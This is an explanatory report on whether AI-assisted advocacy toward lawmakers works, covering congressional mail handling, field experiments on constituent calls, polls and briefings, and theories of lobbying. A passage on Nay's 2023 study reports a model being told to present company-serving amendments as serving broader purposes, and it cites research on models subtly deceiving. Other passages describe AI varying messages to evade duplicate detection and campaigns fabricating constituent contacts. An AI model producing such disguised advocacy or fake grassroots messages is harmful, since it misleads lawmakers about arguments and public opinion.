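# AI-Assisted Advocacy Toward Lawmakers: Whether It Works and When It Is Legitimate

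## How lawmakers are influenced and what AI can do in a campaign

Advocacy is any attempt to influence a public decision. Parents who ask the town council for a pedestrian crossing are advocating, and so is a drug company that presses Congress to drop a clause from a bill. In AI-assisted advocacy, AI does some of the research, writing, targeting or conversation. The forms of advocacy it is used for are much older than AI, and people often use their names loosely.

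Direct lobbying is contact between an organisation's representatives and lawmakers or their staff. eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a US tax regulation for charities, gives the example of an employee who drafts a position letter on a pending bill for members of Congress, then contacts several of them or their aides to seek support. Grassroots lobbying goes through the public, as when an organisation writes to 10,000 people and urges them to write to their senators about a bill. The IRS, the US tax agency, counts a communication as either kind only if it refers to legislation and takes a view on it. Grassroots lobbying must also urge people to act, so a newsletter article that only praises a pending bill does not count. A pamphlet with a coupon for legislators reading "I support a drug-free America" does not count either,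 because it names no bill.

Constituent contact is a message, call or visit to a lawmaker from someone the lawmaker represents, such as a farmer who phones her representative about a water bill. She may be acting on her own or because a farmers' union asked her to. Expert testimony is evidence that a specialist gives to a legislative committee, as when an epidemiologist answers questions about vaccine supply. Testimony can also count as lobbying. Under the tax regulation, an organisation that submits testimony against a bill on its own initiative is lobbying directly, but an answer to a committee's written request for technical advice can fall under an exception.

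Astroturfing means making an organised or paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, invited comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (Kreps and Kriner, Brookings, 2023) describes two large efforts to influence the process. An orchestrated campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million comments, and one college student used a script to submit 7 million in favour of it. Both efforts were easy to detect. Only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of all comments.

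### A letter's path through an office

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Office Operations* lists mail as one of the seven functions that all members' offices share. Evidence on how offices handle it was largely anecdotal until Abernathy's *Managing constituent correspondence*, which drew on a survey and interviews in 2013 and 2014 with staff in 107 offices of the House of Representatives. The most common estimate was about 1,000 contacts in an average week.

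When a constituent emails her representative about a bill, the person who opens the message is usually a legislative correspondent (a junior aide whose main job is the mail), a staff assistant or an intern. Offices want to hear from their own district, so the writer's address matters before her argument does. About three-quarters of offices surveyed had a web form that required a postcode before accepting any text. The office's software files the email automatically and can group it with others that share much of its wording, so staff can easily spot an organised campaign. The aide then tags the email by issue. Almost nine in ten offices did this, but only 65% recorded which side the writer took. The office sends a stock reply if it has one.

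After this point, letters are mostly just counted. Nearly all the offices compiled a mail report for colleagues, typically once a week. About half the reports listed only the top issues, a third listed every issue, and 17% gave only volumes and backlogs. Abernathy found only nine offices that broke the count down into messages for and against. Of the 90 offices that told her who received the report, 70 sent it to the chief of staff and 45 to the member. Only 21 offices ever attached the text of constituents' messages. So a representative may well learn that a bill drew 200 emails without learning what the emails asked for. An unusual letter can get further because it needs a new reply, and in 42 of 99 offices the member personally approved new replies.

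These figures are more than a decade old, and lawmakers' offices have since begun using AI for constituent mail, though more slowly than for their other work. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Ward (2025) testified in December 2025 as head of the House Digital Service that each office still analysed trends in its mail by hand, while AI helped draft form letters. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing the same month, the subcommittee heard that 150 members' offices had licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and that every office could have them from January. House rules allow staff to draft replies with a chatbot but forbid them to give it constituents' information, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Most of the staff members whom The Washington Post interviewed for the article said they did not know the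 rules. In a small state legislature, lawmakers may handle constituent mail themselves. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator with no full-time staff, uses AI for hers.

### What a campaign has to offer

A campaign can give a lawmaker arguments on the merits, information about what constituents want, or labour. One letter may provide all three, but they work in different ways, and easily produced AI text affects each differently.

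An argument is a reason to think that a bill would do good or harm. If a hospital association argues that a staffing rule would close rural wards, the strength of the argument depends on the facts, not on who wrote it or how many copies arrive. When AI helps a small group find and state an accurate argument of this kind, it gives lawmakers something they can use.

Information about constituents is easier to distort. Broockman and Ryan (2016), in *Preaching to the Choir*, point out that legislators often lack detailed knowledge of what their constituents prefer and turn to the mail to find out. Their studies found that Americans prefer to contact politicians of their own party, so the mail is a skewed sample even when every letter is honest. Because writing a letter takes effort, a letter has also shown the office that the issue matters to the person who wrote it. Kreps and Kriner argue that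 language models weaken this signal by making credible text trivial to produce. A constituent who uses a chatbot to put her real opinion into better English still represents her position accurately, but her letter reveals less about how much she cares.

Lawmakers' offices are short of labour, which includes research, summaries, draft questions and the text of amendments. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical subjects, in the 1990s, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes lobbyists, companies and outside groups providing that advice instead. A Senate committee aide told the Washington Examiner that staff received more paper than they could digest. Political scientists have based a theory of lobbying on this shortage, and they call free work for lawmakers who already agree a "legislative subsidy". Outside labour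 helps only if the office does not have to redo the work.

### The tasks AI can take on

AI can write constituents' messages, or vary one message so that no two copies match. This removes the repeated wording that exposed the net neutrality comments, and it would also make the software that congressional offices use to group similar emails less effective. A campaign over air-quality rules in California is an early case of AI-assisted public comment.

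AI can also do research and drafting for lobbyists, and help them work out which bills threaten a client, which lawmakers to approach and which members of the public to mobilise. It can hold conversations too. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) reported that US election campaigns were using bots, taught to sound like the candidate, to exchange personalised text messages with voters. A legislator's aide, however, has different reasons to listen than a voter does.

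*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) was an early demonstration of using AI both to identify bills relevant to a company and to draft letters about them. Nay gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual filing to the US securities regulator. The model was asked whether the bill was relevant to the company, why, and how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. If it answered yes, another prompt told it to write a persuasive letter to the bill's sponsor.

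The model judged relevance correctly for 75.1% of 485 bill–company pairs. Because most bills are irrelevant to most companies, always answering "no" would have scored 70.9%, so the model got only about 20 more pairs right than that rule would have. It was also overconfident, giving a confidence score above 90 for 433 of the pairs but getting only 79% of those right. Nay was impressed by the improvement over OpenAI's previous model, which had scored 52.2%.

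The letters were fluent but did not at first serve the client's interests. Writing on behalf of Alkermes, a drug company, the model supported a bill to make the government negotiate drug prices under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Nay then told the model that the company wanted profits and disliked regulation, and instructed it to propose changes that would help the company while presenting them as serving broader purposes. The next letter praised the bill's goals and asked that negotiators take account of research, manufacturing and marketing costs, giving fair prices as the reason. Nay did not test how any congressional office responded to the letters. He thought the technology might make some lobbying affordable for nonprofits and individuals, but worried that firms would have an incentive to supervise it less and less.

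*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks for language models, includes the same question about bills and companies. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) introduced a larger dataset for studying models that propose amendments. It has 4,439 bill–company pairs, compared with about 500 in the original, but includes only short bills.

AI use in advocacy now goes beyond what the tests covered. In 2023 the model answered one prompt at a time, and Nay's program had to shorten long bill summaries to fit them in. The POPVOX newsletter Keeping Pace reported in May 2026 that lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using agents, AI systems that carry out a whole workflow without a person present, for constituent outreach, policy monitoring and tracking legislation. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) reports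 that outside groups and congressional staff now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT.

Lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel put members' proposals into legal form. One person who has advised the office said that fixing AI drafts takes longer than writing the bill from scratch. This is a single anonymous account, but the head of the office, Warren Burke, similarly testified that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review. The drafts can contain mistakes that a layman would miss, such as confusing a tax credit with a tax deduction, or defining "state" so that a programme excludes Washington DC and tribal nations. Some of the work that the campaign saves is therefore passed on to Congress.

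Congressional aides also use chatbots to summarise long documents, prepare questions for hearings and write amendments, so an AI-written brief may reach a lawmaker only as an AI-written summary. In the summer of 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time-stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, she wrote, "Most staff use it."

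### From a reply to a law

Studies of advocacy measure very different kinds of success. It helps to think of them as rungs on a ladder.

| Outcome | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The office processed the message | Whether the member saw it |
| Meeting | The office gave the campaign some time | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Public statement | The member took a position in the open | Whether the member will act on it |
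| Vote | The member acted on a particular text | Whether the bill passed |
| Law | The measure cleared every stage | How much the campaign had to do with it |

A junior aide can send a reply from the letter library without telling anyone. Members often meet with groups they already agree with. A statement commits a member to less than a vote does, because a member can praise a bill's aim and still object to the bill itself. Five legislators who switch sides reverse a result only if the margin was about ten votes or less, and a bill that passes one chamber can die in the other. Most proposals are dropped long before a vote. In the Congress of 2023–24, the Office of Legislative Counsel prepared 30,494 bills, and members introduced 10,564. The Next Web notes that no bill voted on in either chamber has been found to be written entirely by AI.

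Efforts to influence lawmakers can also skip steps on the ladder. A lobbyist can get a sentence into a bill without anyone making a public statement, and a campaign that receives no replies may still have appeared in the mail report.

The hard part on every rung is finding out whether the campaign made the difference, and the best evidence comes from experiments. In random assignment, researchers use chance to decide who receives a message, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The control group does not receive the message, and its behaviour indicates what would have happened anyway. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study.

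In 2020, Kreps and Kriner sent about 7,200 state legislators emails written by either students or the language model GPT-3, assigned at random, and compared the reply rates. Legislators can't reply to an email they never received, so the study used the students' emails as the baseline instead of an untreated control group. The comparison therefore bears on whether AI-written emails get replies as often as human ones, but not on whether either kind changes a legislator's mind.

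Nay's 75.1% accuracy figure is based on 485 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 79%. The model's true advantage over always answering "no" could thus have been as large as 8 percentage points or close to nothing.

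## Experiments on real lawmakers: constituent contact, district polls and research findings

Kreps and Kriner's email experiment had no untreated control group. Other researchers have worked with real campaigns and left randomly chosen lawmakers uncontacted to test whether contact changes lawmakers' votes. Researchers have also given randomly chosen politicians a poll of their own district or a summary of research. Most of these trials took place in US state legislatures, on bills few voters had heard of.

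### Emails and calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, ran an early trial with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. The coalition was asking supporters to email their legislators, and its software let Bergan direct those requests at a randomly chosen set of legislators. New Hampshire has 424 legislators, and Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, gives the sample as 120.

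Each targeted legislator received only about three emails in the campaign, according to *Exploiting Information Power*, a textbook chapter on lobbying. Bergan (2023) reports in *Seeking Policy Impact?* that the emails still raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. They had no effect on procedural votes.

That estimate is imprecise. If half of the 120 legislators were in each group and about half would have backed the bill anyway, a plain comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The true effect could then be anything from a couple of points to nearly 40. Adjusting for party and past votes can narrow that range, but statistically significant results from small trials still tend to be overestimates, because only large estimates reach significance in them. The textbook chapter advises scepticism about a single study and suggests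 repeating the trial in California and half a dozen other states.

Three emails may also count for more in New Hampshire than elsewhere. A member of its lower house represents only about 3,000 people, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In proportion to population, three emails there equal roughly 760 to a member of the US House of Representatives.

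Bergan's second trial, with Richard Cole, used phone calls. In 2011 the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan and its partners were campaigning for a bill requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) included all 148 state legislators. Bergan and Cole sorted them by party, chamber, past votes and other characteristics so that the groups would be alike, then randomly assigned each legislator to a control group or to a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks.

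A political consulting firm called people in the targeted districts and read them a short script about the bill and the student whose death had inspired it. The firm then offered to connect them to their legislator's office for free so they could ask for a yes vote, and immediately transferred anyone who agreed. The legislators therefore heard from real constituents with real but newly formed opinions, many of whom would probably never have called unprompted. Lobbyists call this form of grassroots lobbying "patch-through calling".

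On the final vote, legislators in the targeted groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those in the control group. Bergan and Cole also tested ten characteristics of legislators, one at a time, to see whether the calls worked better on some than on others. Only party made a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

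### Whether more calls did more

Twenty-two calls seemed to work as well as 65. If anything, the effect was weaker in the 65-call group, though *Writing Your Representatives* notes that the difference was well within what chance could produce. Bergan suggests that a handful of calls is enough because state legislators hear from so few people on most issues. On this view, legislators learn from the first few calls that somebody in the district cares, and they learn little more from the fiftieth.

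The trial was too small to establish this. If Bergan and Cole divided the 148 legislators equally, each of the four groups had 37 members. Two groups of that size would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, yet the whole effect of receiving any calls was only 12 points. If the effect of 65 calls had been five points larger than that of 22, the trial would probably have missed the difference. Bergan and Cole reached the same conclusions when they used the number of calls each legislator actually received instead of the number intended, but that analysis was limited by the same small sample.

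The Michigan trial also tested a narrow range of call volumes. No group received only two or three calls, so we can't tell whether that few would have been enough there, and no group received thousands. Both gaps matter for AI-assisted campaigns, whose main advantage is that the thousandth message costs almost nothing. Technology had already made large volumes of messages cheap before language models were in wide use, according to the political science article *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017). If the first few contacts have most of the effect, AI's ability to multiply them is worth little to a campaign that can already find 20 willing callers in each district. It would be worth more to a campaign that can't find any, but that campaign would be tempted to fabricate constituent contacts.

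Who calls a lawmaker may matter more than how many people call. In a trial by Alan Yan, a call from an interest group's own staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) summarises Yan's trial and then tests lobbyists directly.

### Polls of the district

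Because the people who write to lawmakers are not typical of their districts, a representative poll should be more useful to a lawmaker than constituent letters. Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested the effect of such polling in New Mexico, where legislators met for a special session in the summer of 2008 to consider the governor's spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

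The callers in Bergan's experiment all asked for a yes vote, whereas a poll pushes each legislator towards whatever the district thinks. An advocacy group that sends honest polling to every member will gain votes where its bill is popular and may lose them where it isn't.

A simple comparison of the two groups in New Mexico could understate the effect of the polling, because a legislator who received the poll might have described it to a colleague in the control group. If that changed the colleague's vote too, the groups would look more alike. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data on the assumption that information passes most easily between legislators with similar ideologies. He concluded that the total effect was about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported.

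Coppock corrected that conclusion in 2016, explaining that a coding error had made all the legislators appear equally close to one another ideologically. With the error fixed, the estimates of the indirect effect became much less certain, and there was no longer enough evidence to say that second-hand information had changed anyone's vote. Legislators may still have shared the results. The original finding of a direct effect did not depend on the faulty calculation, but the claim that this effect was really twice as large is no longer supported.

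Kalla and Porter (2021) report more discouraging results in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. In two field experiments, they invited 2,346 US legislators to use an online dashboard showing what their constituents thought about prominent policy issues, based on a large national survey. Only 11% opened it, despite repeated efforts to reach them. Those who did were no more accurate afterwards at judging their constituents' opinions.

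The two results could both be right. The New Mexico legislators were about to vote on new proposals, and many of them probably had little idea what their districts thought. The poll covered those proposals and reached them in time to use. The dashboard covered familiar issues on which legislators already had an impression of public opinion, and they had to look it up themselves. A legislator who has spent ten years forming a view of what local voters think about abortion is likely to give it up less easily than a first guess about a spending package.

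The two studies also measured different outcomes, votes in Butler and Nickerson's and beliefs about public opinion in Kalla and Porter's. A legislator could vote with the district without gaining a better general picture of it, because a poll provided cover for a decision she was already considering or because she knew that somebody had measured local opinion and might publicise it. A legislator might also learn exactly what voters want and vote against them on principle.

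The New Mexico result may also have been partly luck, since it comes from one session of one small legislature. The experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered. A trial could separate the effect of delivery from that of timing by sending fresh polling on a pending bill to half of a legislature and offering the other half the same results on a website.

Even a well-timed poll may have limited influence on a legislator's vote. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. Legislators tended to vote as their constituents did because voters had elected people who shared their ideology, and there was little sign that fear of losing the next election made them do so. This evidence is observational, but it suggests that a poll is most useful on questions where a legislator's ideology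 gives no clear answer.

### Research findings and policy briefings

Some of the most encouraging evidence that research can influence policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters to taxpayers increase compliance. This raised the probability that a municipality adopted the letters by 10 percentage points.

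Reminder letters are cheap, hardly anyone has a political reason to oppose them, and a mayor can introduce them without assembling a majority. A legislator who finds a study convincing still has to deal with party leaders, committee chairs and everyone else with a vote. The Brazilian result is therefore better evidence that politicians can learn from research than that research can get a bill passed.

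Adam Zelizer tested whether policy briefings make legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill, which means publicly adding their names to it. In a southern US state, a nonpartisan staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus briefed randomly assigned members on veterans' bills. Just under 10% of legislators cosponsored a typical veterans' bill, and the briefings raised the rate by about 5 percentage points.

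The following year Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer returned to the same legislature to test whether the same kind of information would work when a lobbyist supplied it. They used 16 veterans' bills, all with some cost. One, for instance, would have reduced state revenue by cutting income tax for disabled veterans. They assigned some legislators to the staffer, some to an outside advocate and the rest to neither. Each briefing covered four bills chosen at random. The advocate, a disabled veteran who was well known in the capitol, met 22 of his 24 legislators.

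The researchers then ran three more trials in a highly professional northern legislature. In two, a college's in-house lobbyist asked every legislator in the study to tweet in support of two state budget items, but sent a one-page research report only to those in the treatment group. In the third, the president of a trade association emailed half of the legislators about student aid and did not contact the others. The ranges in the table are calculated from the researchers' published standard errors.

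| Trial | Legislators | Treatment | Outcome | Estimated effect (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | 81 | Briefing by advocate | Cosponsorship | −1.2 pp (−5.3 to +2.9) |
| South, 2016 | Same 81 | Briefing by staffer | Cosponsorship | +4.0 pp (−2.1 to +10.1) |
| North, 2016 | 210 | Research report by email | Supportive tweet | −1.4 pp (−4.1 to +1.3) |
| North, 2017 | 206 | Research report by email and post | Supportive tweet | −0.9 pp (−4.2 to +2.4) |
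| North, 2018 | 196 | Email from trade association | Supportive tweet | 0 (nobody tweeted in either group) |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The advocate's briefings seem unlikely to have produced an average gain of more than about 3 points. We can learn very little from the last trial, because a message can hardly affect how many people tweet about a subject if none of them tweet about it.

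Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust their own staff more than they trust lobbyists, which is plausible but only weakly supported by their data. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills on which the staffer was to brief them, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But two popular bills had, by chance, come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. Adjusting for this reduced the difference from 10 percentage points to 4, with a range of uncertainty that includes zero. The difference between the staffer's effect and the advocate's could also be due to chance. Zelizer's earlier trial, which involved the same staffer and produced a similar estimate, is better evidence of the staffer's influence.

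Of the four trials, the two with research reports are the closest to what AI offers a small organisation. A page explaining a programme's history, cost and benefits used to take a researcher a day or two, and a language model can now draft one in minutes. The researchers detected no effect from adding such a page in these trials. The trials did not test whether lobbying itself worked, because the control group also heard from the lobbyist. Camp and colleagues point out that the contents of the bills were largely settled by the time the lobbyists got involved, and that expertise might have more influence while someone is still deciding what a bill should contain, a stage the trials did not test.

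A trial in California had a very different result. Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and Yoshinaka worked with a lobbying firm to divide all the state's legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group for a meeting at the Capitol, asked another for a meeting at a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. At each meeting the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy on social media. Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* reports that legislators lobbied socially were more than 25 percentage points more likely to support the policy on social media than those in either of the other groups, and that office meetings made no difference.

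Camp and colleagues give the effect in the same trial as 12 points. The smaller figure may cover everyone the firm invited, and the larger one only those who actually met the lobbyist. Each group had only about 40 legislators, so 12 points amounts to about five people. The legislators who moved were mostly those whose earlier positions were already close to the lobbyist's, which suggests that over dinner the lobbyist persuaded allies to speak up more than she converted opponents. AI can prepare a lobbyist for such a conversation, but it does not help her get the meeting. Donations do help. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) found that congressional offices gave senior-level meetings three to four times as often when they knew the people asking were donors.

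### How politicians read evidence they dislike

A study can change a politician's mind only if she interprets it fairly. Baekgaard, Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested this in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. They found strong signs of motivated reasoning, the tendency to read evidence in a way that protects existing beliefs. Giving the politicians more evidence increased the influence of their prior attitudes on how they interpreted it, although the researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this tendency.

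If this holds for lawmakers elsewhere, a campaign could hurt its own cause by sending an opponent 12 studies instead of two. A reader motivated to disagree can find more grounds for doing so in the extra material, which AI makes very easy to produce. However, the experiment measured how politicians interpreted information in a survey, not how they voted.

Politicians treat constituents in a similar way. Bergan describes two surveys by Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes in which state and local policymakers read a letter from an imaginary constituent and rated the writer as less knowledgeable if the letter disagreed with them. Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan then looked for a way to reduce this bias by asking a national sample of elected local officials to assess an imaginary email for or against a higher minimum wage. In one version the writer claimed to have read a lot about the subject,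 and in another the writer summarised and cited a study.

Officials rated writers who disagreed with them less favorably on every question the researchers asked, including how sincere the writer was and whether the message was a form letter. Citing a study made officials more likely to think the writer understood the issue, and it had a larger effect than only claiming to have read about the issue. It did not lower their ratings of the writer's other qualities. This is useful to a constituent who wants to be taken seriously by an official who disagrees with her, but the official may still vote against her position, and the survey did not measure votes.

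These findings are compatible with those from Brazil. The mayors were learning whether an uncontroversial policy worked, while the officials in the other studies faced evidence or opinions that conflicted with positions they already held. A campaign on a new technical question, such as how a regulator should test a product, starts out closer to the Brazilian case, but it can lose that advantage quickly once the parties take sides.

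Experts also make mistakes with evidence, even without a partisan reason. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers in collaboration with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants changed their beliefs more when a study's results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, so imprecise studies influenced them more than they should have. Few participants were legislators, but the result is a reason for caution about short AI-written summaries, which often give the size of an effect and leave out its uncertainty. For example, a summary might say only that the Michigan calls were worth 12 points.

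### What 12 points would mean in a chamber of 100

A bill that needs 51 votes in a 100-member chamber might have the support of only 45 members. If a campaign arranged constituent calls to every member, and the calls had the effect that Bergan and Cole estimated, support would rise by 12 percentage points to 57 votes, and the bill would pass.

The 45 supporters were already voting yes, so any additional votes must come from the other 55 members. Twelve of them, or about 22%, would have to switch. That is a large effect for a phone call, though it is more plausible if many of the 55 have no firm view.

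The result also depends on how many members the campaign can reach and on the true size of the effect. If the campaign finds willing callers in only half of the districts, spread evenly between supporters and opponents, it should expect six extra votes and a bare majority of 51. If it reaches every member but the true effect is 5 points, it should expect a tie at 50.

Now suppose the bill is partisan. The 45 supporters are the minority party, and the majority party's leaders have told their 55 members to vote no. Fifty of them will vote no regardless of what their constituents say, because they agree with their leaders or fear losing a committee post or a primary election. That leaves five members whom a call could influence. If each has the same 22% chance of switching, the campaign gains about one vote and the bill fails with 46. Even if all five switched, it would have only 50 votes.

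The calls in this example are as persuasive as they were before, but the average effect across the chamber has fallen from 12 points to about one because fewer legislators are left to persuade. A trial with 100 legislators can't detect a one-point change, so a researcher running one in that chamber would almost certainly report no significant effect.

A small effect can still matter if the vote is close. If the same bill had started with 49 supporters, the campaign would need only two of the five persuadable members and would have about a 30% chance of getting them. So a campaign on a contested bill needs to know who is undecided much more than it needs a large number of messages, and AI may be more useful for identifying undecided members than for producing messages.

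### Where the results might not apply

Bergan expects constituent contact to have smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues. The anti-bullying bill received little media coverage, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it, although some Republicans opposed it because they saw it as a way to promote gay rights. In the Washington Examiner's *Off the Hook*, the political scientist Matt Grossmann says no number of calls would have turned Republicans against tax cuts. He thinks grassroots pressure can matter when the issue is obscure and nearly all callers are on the same side. Campaigns often use it to influence a committee vote or win a cosponsor rather than swing a vote of the whole chamber.

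Nearly all the calls in Michigan came from one side. At least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill, but there was little other campaigning, and neither of Bergan's trials randomly assigned legislators to hear from opponents too. When a bill threatens a large industry, that industry can pay for its own patch-through calls. If AI makes grassroots lobbying cheaper for everyone, campaigns will face organised opposition more often, and estimates from one-sided campaigns will predict their results less accurately.

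It is harder to get noticed in the US Congress than in any state legislature because Congress has heavy mail and professional staff. *Writing Your Representatives* tries to account for this. It assumes smaller effects than those in Bergan's trials, uses congressional records to estimate how many votes a given shift would have reversed, and then adjusts for the country's larger population and the greater attention Congress receives. Its median estimate is that changing the outcome of one vote would take 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million.

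Even that range is probably too narrow, because the model treats each message as adding the same amount to the chance of success. The Michigan trial found no sign of this between 22 and 65 calls, and it couldn't have measured the effect of 10,000. The author has only weak to moderate confidence in the conclusion and warns that the model applies to campaigns of ordinary size. An AI-assisted campaign could easily exceed that size, and the trials provide almost no evidence of how much an additional message would matter then.

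## Lobbying records, staff surveys and expert testimony

The trials in state legislatures worked because the campaigns chose at random which lawmakers to contact. Professional lobbyists rarely agree to that, since choosing whom to see is a large part of their job, so researchers study them mainly through disclosure filings, donation records, interviews and surveys. These sources cover far more of what happens in Washington than any trial does, but they make it hard to tell influence from agreement. If a senator meets farm lobbyists every week and votes for farm subsidies, the meetings may have won her vote, or she may already have supported subsidies because she represents a farming state like Iowa.

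### Why lobbyists work with their allies

Political scientists studying US trade policy reported in 1963 that lobbyists spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them. The two leading theories of lobbying had trouble explaining why experienced, well-paid professionals would do this. Hall and Deardorff (2006) tried to explain it in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*.

In the first theory, lobbying is an exchange of campaign money for votes. No court would enforce such a bargain, so either side could break it. The sums are also oddly small. The median donation from a political action committee, a fund through which US organisations give to candidates, was well under $1,000. One study of the 1985 farm bill found that farm groups increased their donations by only $180 during the debate. Donors also give most to legislators who would probably have supported them anyway,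 and congressional offices welcome think tanks that donate nothing.

The other theory treats lobbying as persuasion. A lobbyist knows something the legislator doesn't, such as how a policy would work or what the district thinks, and chooses what to reveal. Because the lobbyist gains by slanting the truth, the legislator has to judge when to believe it. If lobbying worked mainly like this, lobbyists would concentrate on undecided legislators, but they mostly don't. A legislator deciding how to vote can also ask colleagues, party leaders and committee staff, and hardly needs the long reports that lobbyists supply.

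Hall and Deardorff's alternative rests on five assumptions. Legislators have to work to influence policy, because writing amendments and building coalitions take effort that voting does not. Their time and their staff's time are limited. They care about several policies, and about some more than others. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues. A lobbyist can therefore achieve a lot by doing some of the work for a legislator who already shares the lobbyist's goals. This does not change the legislator's opinions, but it lets the legislator do more about them.

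Suppose a legislator's office has 40 staff hours a week and would spend 10 on clean air and 30 on everything else. A lobbyist does eight hours of the clean-air work, for instance by writing a speech that the legislator had already decided to give. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant. The office now has the equivalent of 48 hours, and if its priorities keep the same proportions, 12 go to clean air and 36 to other subjects. The staff cut their own clean-air work from 10 hours to four, so the lobbyist's eight hours add only two to the total spent on her cause. In the office of a stronger ally, who would have spent 30 of the 40 hours on clean air, they would add six.

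Usually, however, the office has to do some of the work too. A lobbyist can suggest an amendment, but only a member can introduce it, and an aide has to drop other work to settle the details and find supporters. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. If the lobbyist adds one hour for every hour the staff spend, then *h* staff hours produce 2*h* hours of clean-air work and leave 40 − *h* for everything else. The original ten staff hours now produce 20. Because each hour achieves twice as much, the legislator may also move more time to the issue. Spending 15 staff hours would produce 30 hours of clean-air work and leave five fewer hours for other subjects.

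This explains why lobbyists favour their strongest allies, especially committee leaders, whose effort moves a bill further. Helping an opponent would be self-defeating. Nobody has to enforce a bargain, because the legislator is pursuing her own aims, and a lobbyist has little reason to mislead a legislator who shares the lobbyist's goal. It may also help explain why the lobbyists in the trials by Camp and colleagues achieved so little, since they were randomly assigned legislators whom a working lobbyist might never have chosen.

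Hall and Deardorff do expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. They think these conditions seldom occur together, because so much of a bill's content is settled in committee or in private.

Pressure from constituents can also change how hard a legislator works on an issue. Hall and Deardorff imagine a campaign that teaches parents how air pollution affects children with asthma. A legislator who favours clean air may put more effort into it, an opponent may become less active without changing her vote, and someone in the middle may switch sides. The trials of constituent emails and calls measured only votes, so they would not have detected the first two effects.

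### A test using tariffs

For years, researchers tested the theory mainly by checking whom lobbyists contacted. Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, asked what the theory implies for policy. In their model, each legislator wants the tariffs that suit her district, and the national tariff is a weighted average of what legislators want. Lobbying gives a legislator more weight without changing the tariffs she wants.

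An industry's tariff is then proportional to *D*Ω − 1, where *D* is the number of districts and Ω is the average weight of the legislators who represent the industry's workers. With 100 districts of equal weight, Ω is 0.01 and the tariff is zero. If steelworkers' legislators have an average weight of 0.012, the expression equals 0.2 and steel gets some protection. Steel gets the same protection whether its own lobbyists or the car industry's gave those legislators their extra weight. An industry should therefore benefit from sharing districts with other industries that lobby heavily.

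Serlin and You found this pattern in US tariffs from 1989 to 2016. When their measure of shared location rose by two standard deviations, an industry's tariff rose by 17% or 24% of the average tariff, depending on how they measured tariffs. The estimates were similar when they used only changes caused by redrawn district boundaries, which alter an industry's political neighbours without moving its factories. They also found that legislators whose local industries wanted many small tariff-relief bills sponsored more of these bills for other industries. A simple grant would have this effect, since help with one bill frees time for another.

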